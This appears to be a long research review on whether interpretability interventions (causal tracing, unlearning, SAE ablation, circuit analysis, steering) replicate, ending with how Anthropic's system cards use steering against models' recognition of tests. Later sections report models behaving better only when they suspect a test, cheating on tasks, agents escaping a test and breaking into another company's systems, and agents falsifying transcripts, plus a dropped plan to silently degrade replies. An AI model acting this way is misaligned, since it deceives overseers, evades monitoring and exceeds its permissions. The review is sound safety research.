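If researchers knew where a model stores a fact, they could in principle change only that part of the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues located each fact with causal tracing. For the prompt "Paris is located in", for example, researchers add random noise to the word "Paris" until the model no longer predicts "France". They then copy activations from the undisturbed prompt into a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability of "France" this restores. Layers that restore a lot of it appear to carry the fact. Separately, Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME to rewrite each fact at various layers so that the model would give a false answer.

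Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's results alone make this finding look stronger than it is, because the average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one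 layer can override information that the model adds at others.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that causal tracing finds the wrong components. In their account, some layers look up a fact and add it to the activations, and later components turn it into an answer. Tracing tends to find the later components because they affect the output most directly. Editing these later components may block one way of answering but leave the fact accessible in other ways.

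To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then retrained only those layers to assign false sports to 16 or 64 athletes, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When tested with multiple-choice questions instead of sentence completion, these models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other ways. Retraining them on half of the changed facts, as Deeb and Roger did, brought back about 20% of the original answers on the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

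These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo, Syed and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than retraining the whole model. Their controls were good because they compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen components of the same total size.

However, the evidence that this approach resists recovery is narrow, because it comes from a single task with three possible sports. Changing the sport of every basketball player at once made the test invalid, since retraining on some players naturally affected the rest. On a broader set of facts, no version of the edited models recovered much, so the test could not show which was best. Replacing one athlete's sport is also much simpler than removing a field such as virology, where many facts depend on each other.

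### SAEs as conditional guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues responded to the poor results of SAE unlearning by intervening only on suspicious prompts. They chose features that were much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text, then calculated the share of tokens in each prompt on which at least one of these features was active. If the share was above a threshold, usually one that only 5% of ordinary texts exceed, they set all the chosen features to a large negative value for the whole prompt. Otherwise they did not intervene.

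Muhamed and colleagues' method lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy to 29.6% on the biology questions the model originally got right, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' earlier SAE method. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 99% of the original in each case. Muhamed and colleagues chose each method's settings by its scores on the same tests, so the exact figures are probably optimistic for all three. Their method's advantage over the earlier SAE method is still large, and removing its threshold brought back the damage to other knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes a similar approach.

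This is good evidence that SAEs can suppress a topic with few side effects on these tests, but not that they remove it. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues had the model unlearn a collection of news articles. Its score on questions about the articles fell by 98.5%, but its tendency to reproduce their text word for word fell by only 44.2%. With the guardrail active both during and after further training, protection lasted for only about seven of ten passes through the data. Muhamed and colleagues assume that attackers cannot directly tamper with the weights or the guardrail, and say the method does not guarantee complete removal.

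Łucki and colleagues excluded a similar prompt filter from their comparison because it does not change the model's weights and so does not count as unlearning by their definition. By that standard, the SAE guardrail should be compared with other filters, such as a linear probe, which separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in Google DeepMind's test. Muhamed and colleagues compared their method with six unlearning methods but not with a probe or a prompt.

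### Where results stand in 2026

Researchers still regard recovery as an unsolved problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that current methods lack robustness for poorly understood reasons. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, as safety training does. Both papers largely rely on the 2024 results, the first on Deeb and Roger's 88% and the second on the work of Łucki and colleagues, so they show that the findings are widely accepted but do not replicate them further.

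According to the survey, recovery may be quick because NPO can leave the weights in a state where the model performs badly on the unwanted topic, but almost any small change undoes the effect. Some newer methods therefore look for weights where the unlearning survives the most damaging small change found during training. Such training may make recovery slower or require more resources without removing the knowledge, so it needs testing against attacks its designers did not plan for.

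Researchers still compare many methods by quiz scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reported a method with lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy in two models. Those scores are evidence that the method suppresses knowledge better, with fewer measured side effects, but not that it removes the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates thirteen methods for models that act as agents, similarly criticizes work on weight-based methods for treating quiz answers as sufficient evidence of what a model still knows. Researchers also continue to propose methods that intervene only while the model runs, such as the one in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

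Published tests most often reproduce the low score but show that the knowledge was only suppressed. This happened with RMU in two models, with two other methods on facts from original training, and to a lesser extent with NPO. Missed side effects are less common, partly because the original papers often reported side effects, as Li and colleagues did for virology. Failure to reproduce the low score at all is rarer still for RMU, but it happened with gradient ascent and NPO when Muhamed and colleagues limited the side effects. There are few published tests, and most use multiple-choice questions on models with at most 9 billion parameters. Missing code can also prevent outsiders from repeating a recovery test, as with the unlearning repository in Bai and colleagues' audit.

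Suppression can still help a company that keeps its weights private and controls further training, since most users cannot carry out the strongest attacks. It offers much less protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

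## Whether ablation results survive a change of analyst

Researchers who used causal tracing to find where a model stores facts chose different layers from researchers who used probes. This kind of disagreement also matters to a safety team that switches off part of a model, because the team relies on an analyst's finding that this part produces the behaviour the team wants to stop. If another competent analyst would have chosen a different part, the team may be switching off the wrong one.

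### How ablation supports a claim

If removing a component ruins a behaviour, the component matters for it. If removing everything outside a circuit leaves the behaviour intact, the circuit is enough to produce it. Researchers usually summarise a circuit test with a faithfulness score. In the task where a model must complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John", the score is

faithfulness = (lead of "Mary" in the circuit alone) / (lead of "Mary" in the full model) × 100%,

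where the lead is the difference between the two names' logits. If "Mary" leads by 3.5 in the full model and by 2.8 in the circuit, the score is 80%. The original analysis of this circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, reported 87%.

Anyone who runs such a test has to choose:

- whether to remove whole components or only particular connections between them
- what to put in their place, such as zeros, random noise, an average over many prompts or the value from another prompt
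- whether to do this at every token or only where the circuit is supposed to operate
- which prompts and metric to use, and how large the circuit may be.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven published studies and found no two the same. They then kept the name circuit fixed and changed only the test. Ablating connections instead of whole components, at the tokens the circuit specifies, raised the typical score well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The circuit that scored −4.2% in Bai and colleagues' audit might have scored much better with another kind of ablation.

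The score even depends on whether analysts average before or after dividing. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit also scored substantially higher when they averaged the percentages.

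Some of these differences arise because the tests remove different information. Setting a component to zero deletes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar prompts deletes only what varies between them, such as which name is correct. A circuit therefore needs more parts to pass the zero test than the averaging test.

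Miller and colleagues showed that the kind of ablation can change which connections appear to matter. They used tiny networks built directly from short programs, so how they work is known. In one network, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the network, but copying in its value from another input changes nothing. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods that copy values between inputs, but had scored them against the circuit that zeroing requires. All three seemed to miss parts of that circuit, but they scored perfectly against the circuit that copying requires. A second analyst who wants to check a circuit must therefore use the same kind of ablation or show that a different one tests the same claim.

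### One circuit under thousands of settings

Mahale varied these choices together, also on GPT-2 small and the name task. He registered his plan in advance and took every setting from published code. The grid combined seven ways of finding a circuit, seven kinds of ablation, four metrics, three size cut-offs, two prompt wordings and five random samples of prompts. For ablations that need altered prompts, it also included four ways of altering them. One way of finding circuits crashed every time because of a software library error, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

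A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few, a moderate number or many components. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two combinations picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

N is the number of combinations, n is the number that gave a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten analysts split five, three and two among three conclusions. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, of which 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The other 62 disagree, so the flip rate is 69%. If nine analysts agreed and one dissented, the flip rate would be 20%, the threshold Mahale had set in advance for calling the claims unstable.

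| Combinations compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with size left out of the claim | 38.2% |

The most common claim, early layers and many components, made up 41.1% of the total. Even the most lenient version of Mahale's acceptance rule would require about twice that share. The main alternative, late layers and few components, made up 28.5%. Using the same metric increased agreement more than matching any other single setting, but most pairs that shared a metric still disagreed.

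Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, because larger circuits involve more components. Even among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers. Random circuits disagreed more often than those found by the search methods, so their results are not purely random.

However, the 27.1% is probably too favourable to the methods. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, over a third of the total, all led to the same claim, because a circuit that large involves nearly every component. Mahale also gives separate flip rates for each circuit size, using claims that include the number of components. These rates average 27.5% across all sizes, but would average about 45% without the two largest.

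Mahale also measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 4%, which is what two circuits of 100 connections would have if they shared eight. This figure exaggerates the conflict, because a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1%.

Mahale found little sign that circuits with different connections did the same job. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples. Unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree almost as often.

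Real analysts might disagree less than the grid suggests. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from about 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only 10 connections. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that fails on half the examples. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, whereas researchers tend to copy each other's settings. On the other hand, real analysts could disagree more because the grid includes only methods that one software library offers. The study covers one model and one task. When Mahale published it, he had registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

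### Changing the prompts or the search method

Some of the instability comes from the model itself, because a connection that matters on one prompt may matter little on the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. Most researchers use a faster approximation, and with it the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Researchers then average the effects and keep the connections above a cut-off, so a small change in the data can change which connections they keep.

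Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three models and three tasks. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 with new prompts from the same source and 0.80 with reworded prompts, though the reworded prompts covered only two of the tasks. Overlap may have been lowest with resampling because it repeats some prompts and drops others, which makes the prompts in each search less varied. The circuits were also less stable in two Llama models with about a billion parameters than in the smaller GPT-2.

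Changing the search method could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, two search methods found different circuits for predicting a later year in a date range, one with 28 connections and the other with 10. Each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. This is good evidence that different circuits can account for a behaviour about equally well.

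The overlap was just as low on the name task, but there the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither analyst would have had a good explanation. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the overlap with a typical circuit was much higher, between 0.53 and 0.96. Those circuits still disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts, so analysts can agree on a circuit that explains the behaviour badly.

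The sample of prompts barely affected Mahale's flip rate but changed these circuits considerably. The two results are compatible because Mahale's claims are only about a group of layers and a rough size, and individual connections can change without altering either.

### Two papers and the third that reconciled them

Lan and colleagues base their call for auditing guidelines on a disagreement between human analysts about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and the network has to predict which single shuffle gives the same result as two given shuffles in a row.

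In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such a network represents each shuffle as a matrix and in effect multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it uses cosets, which are sets of related shuffles. For instance, all the shuffles that move the third object to first place form one coset.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both papers had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges them among themselves. With five objects, the set can be five vectors spaced evenly in four dimensions. Knowing where the matrix sends one vector narrows the shuffle down to a coset, so matrices and cosets can describe the same computation.

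To check this explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote a program that uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy without testing every pair of shuffles. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. With the new explanation, the program ran three times faster than testing all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

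This is a stronger test than another ablation because its result does not depend on which replacement values or prompts an analyst chooses. It still leaves more than half the networks without a guarantee of 95%. It is also far from practical for language models, because they have too many possible inputs to list and the right answers often have no exact definition.

### Edits that use a dormant route

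Analysts who agree on an edit's effect can also interpret it differently. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along one direction can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x and comes entirely from h₃, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. Suppose an analyst runs the network on the input 1 but replaces the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from the input 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit took information from h₁, which the network ignores, and sent it through h₂, which is normally inactive, but the analyst could wrongly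 conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2's handling of the name task. They found a direction that carries the order of the two names in a part of layer 8 that the original analysis had considered unimportant. Editing it cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect later layers, though it should have changed little if the model used this direction. A direction in the model's main activations after layer 8 passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. An effect above 100% means that the edit makes the wrong name score higher than the correct one on average.

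Makelov and colleagues think dormant routes could also explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually contain a portion that has no effect. In the small network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its ineffective portion leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and editing along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction.

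This counterexample works only if the remaining portion keeps its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues edit along directions of length 1, and rescaling the portion to that length gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes the check. The misleading direction also passes, because the portion it leaves points the same way. The small network therefore gives no reason to trust or distrust the check. The best evidence from GPT-2 does not depend on the check. Replacing the entire activation in the suspect part of layer 8 moved the lead by 8% the wrong way, although editing a single direction within that part had a large effect.

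Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object that the 46.7% figure overstates the edit's effect, since the edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer. GPT-2's average lead of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and cutting that lead by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a considerable effect, even though the model usually still chooses the correct name.

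The reply is more convincing about the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so we have little reason to expect it to work on other pairs. The general warning still holds. A successful edit shows that a direction can change the output, but claiming that the model normally uses it requires further evidence. Shih and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about function vectors, which worked without restoring the model's natural state.

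### Ablating the same feature in another SAE

Two analysts who train SAEs on the same activations will get different dictionaries if they start from different random seeds. An earlier study found that only about 30% of features recurred across seeds. Many of the SAE studies described so far used the same public dictionaries for Gemma 2, so the agreement between them does not show whether their results would hold with newly trained ones.

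Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds for each of three set-ups and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Similar directions are not enough, because two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore ablated each feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the network's output:

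error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²,

where δ₁ is the change from ablating the original feature, δ₂ is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums run over all the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change.

| Set-up | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | On new images | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
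|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 316 | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,045 | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,783 | 368 |

The controls are convincing evidence that many features have a genuine counterpart in another SAE. No pair passed when the partner came from an SAE with random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. The counts also hardly changed on new images. But an analyst cannot assume that any particular feature has a counterpart. In the first set-up, 208 of the 512 pairs whose features agreed best in direction and in what activates them still failed.

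The large differences in pass rate between the set-ups are harder to explain. The SAEs with the lowest pass rate averaged 552 active features per image patch, compared with 76 for those with the highest. A dictionary that uses so many features at once may be less likely to learn the same ones each time, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. Li did not test language models. Running the same experiment on Gemma would show how much published feature ablation results depend on which SAE the researchers used.

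### Two SAE benchmarks that rely on ablation

Analysts often compare SAEs using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, two of which use ablation. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related classes, such as professions. It ablates the features whose removal most damages one probe and checks whether the others still work. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on misleading data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. In that case, it ablates the features most associated with sex and measures how much of the bias disappears.

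*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR. Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. When TPP ablated 50 features, the average score was 0.094. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, so the test would miss all but very large improvements. SCR was less noisy.

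A sensible test should also give better scores as an SAE learns. But TPP and SCR scores both fell during training when the tests ablated 500 features, and SCR fell in two of four SAEs even when it ablated only ten. When four similar SAE designs were each trained from three seeds, a different design scored best for each seed on several versions of TPP and SCR. An analyst who used one of those versions and trained each design once would have reported a winner that was largely due to luck.

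To check the scores against a known answer, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Test | 10 features ablated | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
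| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Although these figures alone would support using TPP with many features and SCR with few, the case against both tests is strong. They failed in several unrelated ways, and the problems during training appeared in a real language model. At all three settings, TPP correlated negatively with whether features are active at the right times, another measure of quality. With ten features, SCR scored a perfect SAE lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin varied the artificial data, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

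Other tests did better. The most reliable was a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, though even this was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. RAVEL tests whether editing one fact about an entity leaves related facts unchanged, and one of its scores varied by only 0.2% between runs. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

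### Ablation findings that did replicate

Some parts of the name circuit have held up when other researchers examined them with different methods. In the original analysis, a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 signalled which name to avoid. Makelov and colleagues found a direction just after layer 8 that carried this signal, and editing it changed the model's answer 74.8% of the time. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search with the same model and prompt generator and got about 70%. For the disputed direction in layer 8, they got 4%, almost the same as the 4.2% Makelov's team found, so the two teams disagree only about what the measurements mean.

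Wu, Geiger and colleagues then checked individual heads. Leaving out heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 did the most damage, which matches the original account. But neither head could carry the signal alone, and together they changed the answer less than 20% of the time. The original analysis had identified the most important heads, but the model also relies on heads outside that short list.

Methods for finding circuits also do well when everyone uses the same test. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition with a fixed kind of ablation, fixed metrics and hidden test prompts. One metric measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. On the name task, one of the strongest methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in four models, from GPT-2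 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Results were weaker on hard science questions, where the methods tested on Llama scored between 0.18 and 0.37.

One team in the competition resampled the data and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Its circuits were among the best on most tasks, although they did badly on one set of multiple-choice questions. This filtering addresses the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. The metric measures how closely a circuit behaves like the full model, whichever connections it contains, so two teams with equally good scores could still have found different circuits.

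## Where safety decisions already rest on these interventions

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, reporting how it tested the model and what it found. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, in which case its score does not predict what it will do for real users. Ordinary tests can't solve this problem, so since September 2025 the cards have included steering experiments aimed at it.

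### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The pragmatists at Google DeepMind cite the Sonnet 4.5 result as a success for simple steering vectors. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the main test, which used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting files that incriminate it. Over 80% of the model's replies mentioned that the scenario looked like a test, and none included a harmful action.

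Anthropic's researchers then picked 14 directions that they suspected represented the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each direction at every token and counted the harmful actions.

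| Test | Replies that mentioned testing, without steering | Harmful actions without steering | Harmful actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but most of them either left the rate of harmful actions unchanged or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved, because the steered rates stayed below those of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The research sabotage results strongly support the claim of improvement, since Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in over 40% of those scenarios. The honeypot results barely support it, because Sonnet 4's rate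 there was about 11%, and chance could easily produce the difference between 9 and 11 harmful actions in 100 prompts.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features. This reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no harmful actions, so a disturbance of that size is not enough to cause misconduct. But the researchers matched the random features in length only to the ten chosen features. They did not standardise the lengths of the four contrasting-prompt vectors, and according to Google DeepMind the best vector was one of those four, so the vector with the largest effect has no random control of the same length. The researchers also tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without garbling the text, and they say more systematic tuning would increase confidence in such experiments.

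Anthropic could not rule out that the directions themselves affect behavior, an explanation Google DeepMind also raised. It considered this unlikely because the contrasting prompts do not mention right or wrong and the chosen features do not appear to represent ethics. The wording of the prompts offers some reassurance, but the apparent meaning of the features offers less, because feature labels can be misleading.

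Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. The researchers collected ten replies to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, taken partway through training. Among replies that did not mention testing, the natural activity of four of the features only weakly predicted which ones were harmful. This is only a correlation, but it makes it somewhat less likely that steering worked only through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

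When the researchers repeated the steering on this earlier version, harmful actions rose more than they did in the final model. In a separate test on the final model, another AI system played the user in long conversations, and the strongest directions again had larger effects than random features. Both are useful tests of generalisation, but the same team ran them.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to the Opus 4.6 findings, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested modestly increased some kinds of misconduct in automated audits, mainly helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts. It had limited effects elsewhere.

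Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that noticing a possible test might be part of how the model notices misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. Which explanation is right matters for a release decision, and Mowshowitz comments that it shouldn't be very hard to find out. He also notes that a steered model could still recognize tests largely as well as before, even when it doesn't mention them. The misconduct rate under steering is therefore not an upper limit on misconduct in real use.

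*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the new tool Anthropic used to look for this unspoken recognition. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so a convincing description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

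In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cites interpretability evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a score for test recognition. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence connects test recognition to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much recognition changes the model's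 behaviour, or in which direction.

The objection is fair. A score of 6 means that the recognition caused the model's choice, and a judge who reads internal evidence can't confirm that without changing the recognition and checking whether the model still makes the same choice. Despite its weaknesses, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did change the recognition.

A prompt can test part of the same question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards), but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single task, picked because a similar change had been revealing before, but anyone who can use the model can repeat the test. Its main limitation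 is that the added line only gives the model a reason to suspect a test. Steering can try to remove suspicion the model already has, which comes closer to showing what a developer needs to know.

### What outsiders can check

Without access to Claude's activations, outsiders can test the method only on other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines test recognition in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It rebuilds the linear probes from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues and uses the resulting directions to steer the models. It scales each steering vector to the average length of the model's activations, which makes steering strengths easier to compare than in Anthropic's experiment.

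Other researchers can rerun a study like this from start to finish, but their results wouldn't establish whether the Claude result is correct, because steering methods often work in one model and not in another. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the description tool's code and trained versions for open models, which lets outsiders evaluate the tool but not check what it found in Opus 4.6.

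External reviewers have mostly worked from documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists as its evidence the report, the system card, outside research, METR's own measurements and some unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a conclusion follows from a steering result, but they can't test whether the result would replicate.

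Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator. Still, the case for access is strong for interventions, because nobody can replicate a steering experiment on a private model without access to its activations.

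Investigators sometimes have no evidence from a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report, and he says the same of OpenAI's own report. METR could not send prompts to the main model involved. It also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence from the model's activations might have helped where the transcripts were unreliable, but methods for analysing activations over such long tasks are still immature.

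### Steering and monitoring in products

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use steering as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The *System Card* said Anthropic would make the model less effective on a small group of requests related to building advanced AI models, without telling the user. It would do this through altered prompts, steering vectors or small changes to the weights. The card's original text, preserved in a forum copy, estimates that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

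Many researchers protested. In *10th June 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and now visibly sends such requests to the older Opus 4.8.

The protests were about secrecy, which would also have made the steering almost impossible to test from outside. A user who got a bad answer could not have told whether steering or an ordinary mistake had caused it. A replication failure would have mattered immediately here. If the vectors did not work on real requests, steering would have offered no protection. If they had broad side effects, like the refusal edits that changed share price forecasts, they would have damaged work that Anthropic meant to leave alone. Switching to a weaker model is a simpler safeguard with more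 predictable effects.

Anthropic has also used SAE features to monitor training. Third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview (*Section 4b*) describe an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and checked them for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A feature can be useful for this even if it has no effect on the behaviour, because someone can read a flagged transcript and see whether anything is wrong.

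The developer of a probe that screens users' requests in a finished product can measure how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, and retrain it when the results get worse. If another team failed to find the same direction in a different model, that would be a problem for a theory of how models represent harm, but the original probe would still work. A drop in accuracy on longer conversations or new kinds of jailbreak would be far more serious for the developer, even if the probe's direction replicated perfectly.

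### Documentation under the EU AI Act

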